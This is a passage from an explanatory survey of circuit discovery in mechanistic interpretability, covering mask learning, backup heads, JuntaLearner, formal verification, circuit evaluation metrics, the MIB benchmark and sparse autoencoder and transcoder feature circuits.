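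Scores that take little compute thus seem to suffice when a few connections produce most of the behavior, and to fail when the mechanism is spread across more of the network. The exact search sometimes fails too. When the model had to name a country's capital, ACDC closed at most 72 percent of the divergence at any of the three thresholds Khadka tried.

### Learning a mask

A third approach, used in subnetwork probing (2021), attaches an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 to every component and trains all the gates together while the network's own weights stay fixed. In Conmy and colleagues' adaptation, a gate at 1 passes the base activation, a gate at 0 passes the counterfactual one, and values in between mix the two. Training balances accurate output against the number of open gates, and a final step rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

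Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the counterfactual activation with random noise:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the component's activation, $\lambda_i$ its gate, and $\epsilon_i$ noise with the same mean and variance as the component's activations across a batch of inputs. The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a prediction:

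$$\min_{C} \; -I(Y; C) + \beta\, I(G; C)$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a circuit $C$ that determines the network's output $Y$. The second penalises any information that the circuit retains from the full network $G$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Both terms are too hard to compute exactly, so the training minimises an upper bound:

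$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y \,\|\, Y_C) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(C \mid G) \,\|\, p(C)\big)$$

The first part compares the output of the original network with the output $Y_C$ of the noisy one. The second measures how far the gated activations are from pure noise. After training, the $k$ components with the highest gates form the circuit.

All the gates change together, so each one reflects how useful its component is when the others are noisy too. Training needs no counterfactual inputs, although Bian and colleagues used them to evaluate the finished circuits. IBCircuit outperformed ACDC and EAP at selecting connections, both on indirect object identification and on the task about years. ACDC was better than IBCircuit at selecting heads on the years task, especially for small circuits. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. In GPT-2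 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, IBCircuit achieved a higher logit difference than EAP with 30,000 to 70,000 of 2.2 million connections, still far too many for a person to read.

Training a mask can also improve its score without revealing anything the network does. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on a network with scrambled weights as a control. Subnetwork probing still improved its score on this network, mainly with zero ablation, which suggests that learning a mask is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

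### When backups hide the main heads

The circuit for indirect object identification also showed that other components can compensate for removed ones, which is a problem for every method that scores components individually. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The negative name movers also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one of them now supported it.

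Other researchers have since observed such self-repair in other models and call it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Its origin is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. The backups are hard to recognise in advance. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues selected, only four resemble name movers during normal operation. Two others attend equally to both names, and one attends more to the wrong name.

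A circuit can score well without backup or negative heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit that had neither, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But when they removed whole groups of heads from both the small circuit and the full model, the two diverged, because only the full model had backups. The 26-head circuit passed this test but failed a harder one, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, and found differences of up to 3.09.

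In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so whether the bottle breaks does not depend on her throw. It does depend on her throw if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits.

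The corresponding step in a network is to pin some downstream components, called witnesses, to their values from the base run so that they cannot compensate. For a set of components $M$ and a set of witnesses $W$, the natural indirect effect becomes

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(x) - Y\big(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x'),\, W \leftarrow W(x)\big)$$

Without witnesses, the backup heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, so the backups would rank first. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged the effect over different choices of witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

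### Scoring sets of components

A network with 1,000 heads has far too many possible sets to test them all. JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an inclusion score, initially zero.
2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads. For each set, add fresh random noise to all inclusion scores and take the $k$ highest.
3. Run the network on base inputs with the heads in one set at their counterfactual values. Optionally, pin some or all of the downstream heads as witnesses. Do this for each set.
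4. Use gradients to adjust the inclusion scores so that sets with a large effect become more likely.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, $k$ goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients they received during training, and take as many from the top as the circuit should contain.

The large sets used at the start can contain a main head together with its backups, so their joint effect shows. The small sets at the end help to distinguish between the heads in a good set. The final inclusion scores would rank heads poorly, because the training algorithm rescales its updates so that the scores of heads with large and small effects change at similar speeds. JuntaLearner therefore ranks heads by the sum of their recorded gradients, after normalising each step and capping unusually large values.

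Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks for each model. They measured necessity (how much performance the model loses without the circuit), circuit faithfulness, and specificity (how much more removing the circuit harms this task than other tasks). Each number in the table is a mean over the 15 model-task combinations that gives more weight to small circuits and has a maximum of 1.

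| Method | Necessity | Circuit faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The three methods below JuntaLearner rank heads by signed effect, which puts heads that work against the correct answer last. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect puts some of these heads near the top, and it lowered EAP-IG's results to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.20.

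On average, JuntaLearner clearly beats EAP-IG but barely beats exact patching of single heads. Its small lead over exact patching is uncertain, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose each model's setting by its results on the same five tasks. On GPT-2 small, JuntaLearner, exact patching and EAP were nearly tied. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on necessity in four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative in three, since it tended to select the same heads for different tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner led on all three measures. It was also four to seven times as fast as exact patching on that model, but slower on the two smaller ones.

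Witnesses helped less than the presence of backup heads would suggest. Pinning all downstream heads lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it raised specificity but lowered the other two scores. The settings in the table use no witnesses for any model. Shrinking the sets worked better on all three models than testing single heads throughout. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from patching several heads at once, which can expose backup heads without any pinning.

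The training objective also affects which circuit a method finds, since the heads that can perform a task on their own need not be the ones whose removal disables it. JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, while Matryoshka Attribution, a rival method, patches everything outside it. Matryoshka Attribution had higher circuit faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations, but JuntaLearner had higher necessity in 12.

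### Learned search and proofs

All these methods start again for each new task. Khadka instead trained a single policy, a small network that chooses the next step of the search, to find circuits for many tasks in GPT-2 small. At each step the policy can stop, remove up to 30 connections or remove every connection that leaves one component. Its reward is the change in

$$\Phi = w\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) - c\,\max(0,\, f^* - f)$$

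where $k$ of $K$ candidate connections remain, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $f^*$ the target. The weights $w$ and $c$ make falling short of the target much more costly than keeping extra connections.

Khadka trained the policy on 12 variants of three tasks and then applied it unchanged to seven other tasks. On the one that requires choosing "he" or "she", it found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.997 that contained all seven components known from earlier work. On the simple syllogism, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.826. On nine of the ten tasks, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits of the same size made of the top-scoring connections. Between 30 and 50 percent of the connections the policy kept had scores too low for top-k selection.

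The policy offers no formal guarantee. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten tasks, and for indirect object identification the policy kept 1,123 connections, over five times as many as ACDC. The policy also cannot search the whole network, so EAP-IG first reduces the roughly 32,000 connections to 3,000. Khadka had to leave out the induction task because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidates.

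Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove properties of a circuit for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. A circuit $C$ is input-robust on a region $\mathcal{Z}$ if

$$\| f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

Here $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit with all other components $\bar{C}$ fixed at values $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. A second guarantee, patching robustness, holds for a fixed image and any values the removed components can take on inputs from the region. To check either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then use a verification program to prove a bound on the difference between the two outputs.

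Their search removes components one at a time, as ACDC does, but only if the proof still succeeds, so every resulting circuit is robust. When they tested removals on sample images instead, the circuits were of similar size, but 9.5 to 46.5 percent were input-robust, depending on the dataset. The proofs took about 3 to 90 minutes per circuit on small image classifiers, and current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

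Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Suppose a network has to output the bit $x_2$, and it combines its units with XOR, under which two equal bits cancel. One unit carries $x_2$ and two others each carry $x_1$. No single unit can be removed from this circuit, since one $x_1$ alone would corrupt the output, but removing both $x_1$ units leaves a correct circuit with one unit. Removing units one at a time can therefore stop too early. They proved that this procedure ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, provided that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions under which their two robustness guarantees together ensure this.

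Even then, a different circuit may be smaller. To find the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components that make the network fail the test when removed together. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the smallest collection of components that meets this requirement is the smallest circuit. In the OR network, that circuit has only one of the two units, while the blocking set also includes the backup.

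## Testing a circuit

A search always returns some circuit, so researchers need to test the result separately. Besides circuit faithfulness, necessity and specificity, they can test minimality (whether the circuit contains anything superfluous) and consistency (whether the same components matter across examples).

### Circuit faithfulness and necessity

Let $m$ be a measure of performance on the task, usually the logit difference averaged over many inputs. The full network $G$ scores $m(G)$. With everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, it scores $m(C)$, and with every component ablated, it scores $m(\varnothing)$. Circuit faithfulness is

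$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model −1 and the circuit 3. The full model scores 5 points above the ablated model and the circuit scores 4 points above it, so the circuit's faithfulness is 4/5 = 0.8. Some studies divide $m(C)$ by $m(G)$ without subtracting the ablated score, which would give 3/4 = 0.75 here. The 87 percent for the hand-built circuit in GPT-2 small is this simpler ratio.

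Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablation removes components that make the correct answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. If the circuit in the example scored 5, its faithfulness would be 1.2. Faithfulness is negative when the circuit performs worse than the fully ablated network.

A faithfulness score near 1 means that the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's average performance on the tested inputs, under the chosen ablation. Changing either the inputs or the ablation can change the score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the hand-built circuit for indirect object identification on newly generated sentences. Its faithfulness was 0.956 when they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, but 0.644 when they replaced them with activations from sentences with three different names.

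To measure necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network intact:

$$N(C) = \frac{m(G) - m(G \setminus C)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the model in the example scores 1 without its circuit, the necessity is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A circuit can score 1 on either faithfulness or necessity and 0 on the other. In the OR network, where either of two units is enough, a one-unit circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a necessity of 0. In the AND network, which needs both units, a one-unit circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a necessity of 1.

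Ablating almost anything does some damage to a network. Li and Subramani therefore compare the circuit with a random set $R$ of other components, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks:

$$N_R(C) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(G \setminus R) - \mathrm{acc}(G \setminus C)}{\mathrm{acc}(G)}$$

If a model's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 20 percent without the circuit, and to 65 percent without the random set, this version of necessity is (65 − 20)/90 = 0.5.

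### Minimality, consistency and specificity

In the simplest sense, a circuit is minimal if removing any one component $v$ changes its faithfulness by at least some threshold $\tau$:

$$|F(C) - F(C \setminus \{v\})| \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } v \in C$$

A circuit with both units of the OR network fails this test, although both are part of the mechanism. Circuit size also depends on the threshold. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pruned connections with ACDC, moving one step up or down among the thresholds they tried changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three.

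For consistency, Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples. The task's circuit $S_P$ then consists of all components that appear in at least a share $P$ of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\mathrm{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

There are two ways to measure specificity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate one circuit and compare the damage to its own task with the average damage to $k$ other tasks:

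$$\min\{1, N(C)\} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max\{0, N_j(C)\}$$

$N_j(C)$ is the circuit's necessity for task $j$. The limits prevent a circuit from getting extra credit when ablating it damages its own task more than full ablation would, or happens to improve performance on another task.

Li and Subramani instead keep the task fixed and compare circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

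$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Each measure can catch an error that the other misses. Almost any ablation harms a fragile task, so its circuit can look specific on the first measure even though its specificity gap is near zero. A destructive circuit can have a large gap, but it scores near zero on the first measure because ablating it harms almost every task.

### Comparing methods across circuit sizes

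Most search methods rank components but don't set the circuit's size, so a fair comparison has to cover many sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, has a circuit localization track for this purpose. The track covers 12 model-task pairs, using four models that range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions.

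For each combination, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network to all of it, and joins the results into a curve $F(p)$, where $p$ is the share of the network in the circuit. Two numbers summarise the curve:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(p)\,dp, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(p)|\,dp$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Values above 1 therefore improve CPR but worsen CMD. A curve that is 0 for the first half of the range and 2 for the second half has a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect curve. Its CMD is also 1, the same as for a method that recovers nothing.

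In 2025, a variant of EAP-IG had the best average performance on the benchmark. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried combining several methods, for example by averaging the scores they give each connection. By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6 on the secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026).

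Matryoshka Attribution learns a score for every component. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components and mixes counterfactual values into the rest. It then adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. This makes the circuits good at the task, but the objective doesn't require them to match the full model's logit difference. Since CPR is roughly the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, a CPR of 5.6 means the circuits typically favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does.

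Arora and colleagues themselves point out this flaw in CPR and another. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10 percent of the network, but they cover only a tenth of the range, so most of the area comes from large circuits. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness has to rise from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the network to all of it.

The choice of summary metric can change which ranking of components scores higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two rankings for a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The second recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1 percent of the components, then overshot the full model's performance. The second had the higher CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and a marginally better CMD. But the first scored higher, 0.76 to 0.59, when they capped faithfulness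 at 1 and averaged it over the logarithm of circuit size, which gives small circuits more weight.

They also compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's public test set, using circuits made of whole components. Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR, mostly because of overshooting, but a worse average CMD (0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner). Matryoshka Attribution still scored higher on faithfulness with the capped, logarithmic average, so overshooting alone does not explain its lead. JuntaLearner did better on necessity and specificity.

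### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can match the model's average performance and still give different answers, particularly where the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a circuit chooses the same answer as the model, separately for inputs the model gets right and those it gets wrong. On indirect object identification, the hand-built circuit with a faithfulness of 0.956 agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5 percent of the sentences the model got right and on 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. Picking one of the two names at random would have matched about half of the errors. The circuit mostly gives the right answer where the model fails, so it cannot explain those failures.

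Circuits found by automated methods had the same weakness on this task. Under mean ablation, they reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 percent of the model's errors, even though they were optimized to match its full output distribution rather than the correct answer. GPT-2 small makes few errors on these sentences, but that seems to explain only part of the weakness. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's objective, the circuit still reproduced only 37.0 percent of them, up from 9.3 percent, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

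Some of the gap arises because the model's errors tend to be narrow choices between answers, which a small disturbance can change. On a set of hard science questions, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0 percent of the model's correct choices and 54.9 percent of its errors, but only 46.7 percent of the correct choices that were as close as the errors. On indirect object identification, the gap remained for every circuit tested, even after accounting for how close the choices were. One exception was a task about Python functions, where an EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

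To recover the missing errors in GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back to the hand-built circuit, each at a particular position in the sentence. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1 percent of the errors in a new set of sentences, up from 14.2 percent, and its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one of the cases they traced, the restored heads changed the name movers' queries, which help determine where they attend, and the circuit then produced the same wrong name as the model. The original circuit had therefore left out influences on the model's output that were not apparent from its faithfulness score.

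### Components that serve every task

Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours named in the prompt, and two sets of science questions. They used five models with about 2 to 4 billion weights and extracted circuits with both EAP-IG and RelP, two of the fast approximations to patching. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10 percent of nodes. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of the examples. The table compares circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons.

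| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse across examples | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Such a circuit may be necessary for addition even if we can learn nothing from it about how the model adds.

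The overlap comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, whatever the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where patching only the first MLP block disabled every task. They left MLP blocks out of their measurements of necessity and specificity, which may be one reason they found more specific circuits.

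Components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's are usually not specific to that task. Li and Subramani also ablated only these components, and for most tasks this harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

Neurons show the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's neurons usually harms that task much more than others, but the neurons vary so much between examples that the task's circuit covers only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit. Indirect object identification is an exception, since ablating its neuron-level circuit did not affect accuracy. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

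A network may well use the same general machinery for many tasks, so low specificity doesn't necessarily mean that the search failed. Li and Subramani suggest that this sharing could help the network generalise. But it limits what researchers can do with a circuit, because changing a component to alter one behaviour may affect many others.

### When discovery methods disagree

To compare EAP-IG and RelP, Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap between the two methods on the same task was 0.23. The overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks was 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. If each circuit had 100 components, these overlaps would mean about 37 and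 72 shared components, respectively.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The closest substitute is to start with a transformer compiled from a program, whose circuit is known, and train another that has the same circuit but more natural weights. This is also difficult, and only 8 of the 30 models trained this way for the study passed a check of the result.

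One method can still outperform another in a particular case. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared equal-sized circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task. In models with more than 160 million weights, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered 2 to 15 percent. The researchers attribute this to EAP-IG ranking connections independently, so that the top-scoring ones may not form a working path.

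### How the choice of examples shapes the circuit

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether two different circuits for one task imply two different mechanisms. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, then has to produce the target. The rule is the same for any words, so they could vary how common the words were in the model's training data without changing the task. They ran ACDC on five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. Three runs for each combination of model and word group produced 75 circuits.

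The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others, so the differences in connections alone don't show that the models process rare and common words differently. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs with new words from the same band also produced different circuits. Most likely, many subsets of the network can perform this task, and small differences in the examples determine which one ACDC finds.

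To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components, and the tests did distinguish the two circuits. The tests could still have missed accuracy differences of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points between frequency bands, or differences between features within a component.

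Many studies would have missed how much the circuits differ, because they test a circuit with all outgoing connections of its components, including those that the search excluded from the circuit. On the copying task, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The opposite mistake is to assume that one circuit means one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with 5 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

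| Examples used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks, but it does not represent a shared mechanism. Of its connections, 15 percent appeared in the addition circuit but not the entity-binding circuit, 55 percent appeared in the entity-binding circuit but not the addition circuit, and 28 percent appeared in both. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful while combining separate mechanisms.

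A circuit that works on one variant of a task can fail on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two or with passive instead of active sentences, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

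The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfers are harder to interpret, since one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. The median overlap between circuits was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap would not have revealed this difference.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for circuits. They score each connection separately on each example, group examples with similar patterns of scores, and find one circuit per group. This method separated examples from different tasks without labels. It also largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, although the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently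 more distinct than those from random groups.

### One circuit per prompt

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) searches for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. This avoids averaging over examples for which the model may use different mechanisms, but the resulting circuit explains only one answer.

Ordinary faithfulness is unreliable for a single prompt, because the full model and the fully ablated one may score almost the same, and dividing by such a small difference inflates any deviation. In one multiple-choice question about marketing, the metric was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the counterfactual version, while the circuit scored 0.10. Its faithfulness came to 2.15, although it favoured the correct option and the model did not. Wu and Barez therefore measure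 the distance from the model's own score, and limit the result to values between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(G) - m(C)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

NDF stands for normalized deviation faithfulness, and $m(\varnothing)$ here is the model's score on the counterfactual prompt. For the marketing question, NDF is 0. If the full model scores 4 and the ablated model scores −1, circuits that score 3 and 5 both have an NDF of 0.8.

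Finding the circuit is also harder with only one prompt, because averaging over many examples normally reduces errors in the gradients. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit computed from a paraphrase sometimes worked better on the original prompt than the circuit computed from the original itself. Their method generates nine paraphrases, uses EAP-IG to compute a circuit from each paraphrase and from the original, and keeps the circuit with the highest NDF on the original.

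On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1.3 percent) had an average NDF of about 0.6. With only the original prompt, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 connections to reach that level. Part of this gain may be luck, because the method picks the best of ten circuits using the same measure it reports. Wu and Barez also compared the circuits for one sentence about two names, each with 500 connections, and found 66 connections that appeared in every circuit.

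They also tested whether circuits with a high NDF are more useful for changing the model's behaviour. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they switched off gender-related features in the best and the worst of the ten circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst.

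## Circuits built from features

Attention heads and MLP blocks often perform several unrelated functions, so a circuit made of them can do well on tests and still have no parts that a person could interpret. Researchers therefore also build circuits from finer components, most often learned features, which a second network finds by breaking activations down into a few active parts.

### Sparse autoencoders

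The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reads an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, such as the output of an MLP block, and rewrites it as a sum of features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $f_i$ that depends on the input. The SAE learns the directions, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ by minimising

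$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most features to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations, a rule called TopK.

The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a model represents New York by adding two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for US cities and one for New York. If an SAE has a feature for each vector, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. The SAE may therefore learn a separate feature for New York and a "US city" feature that doesn't activate for it. This problem is called feature absorption. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen,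 Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, were among the first to build circuits from SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as each activation has dimensions. The reconstructions still missed 1 to 15 percent of the variance. To avoid losing this remainder, they added it back as an error term:

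$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

The nodes of the graph are the features and the error terms. Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect on the output with integrated gradients and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They then scored the connections with a similar approximation and applied a second threshold.

When the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, feature circuits needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of its performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison is biased towards features, because a single error node can carry a whole vector of unexplained activation. Performance fell sharply when the error nodes for the residual stream were removed.

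Their best-known experiment used feature names to correct a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses, but only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers read texts that activated each of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 features to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They needed no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The table shows how often the classifier's output matched each person's profession and gender in a balanced test set, where 50 percent for gender is chance. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of profession and gender.

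| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Based on similarity to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

To check the human judgements about which features to remove, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to find the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy. Removing these gave the same accuracy on profession as removing the features people had chosen, so the judgements were good enough to act on. Relying on human judgement failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

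### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features describe the activations before and after an MLP block, but not how the block turns one into the other. A transcoder addresses this by imitating the block itself. It reads the block's input $x$ and predicts its output through a layer of sparse features $z$, as in this version from Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*:

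$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ sums the contributions of the features $a^{\ell'}$ from all layers up to that point:

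$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

One such feature can take the place of a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the circuit shorter.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP block. For an 18-layer language model, a replacement model with 10 million transcoder features produced the same top token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

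To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model until it reproduces the original's activations exactly. They add error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values. Each feature's total input $h_t$, before its activation function, is then a plain sum over earlier nodes:

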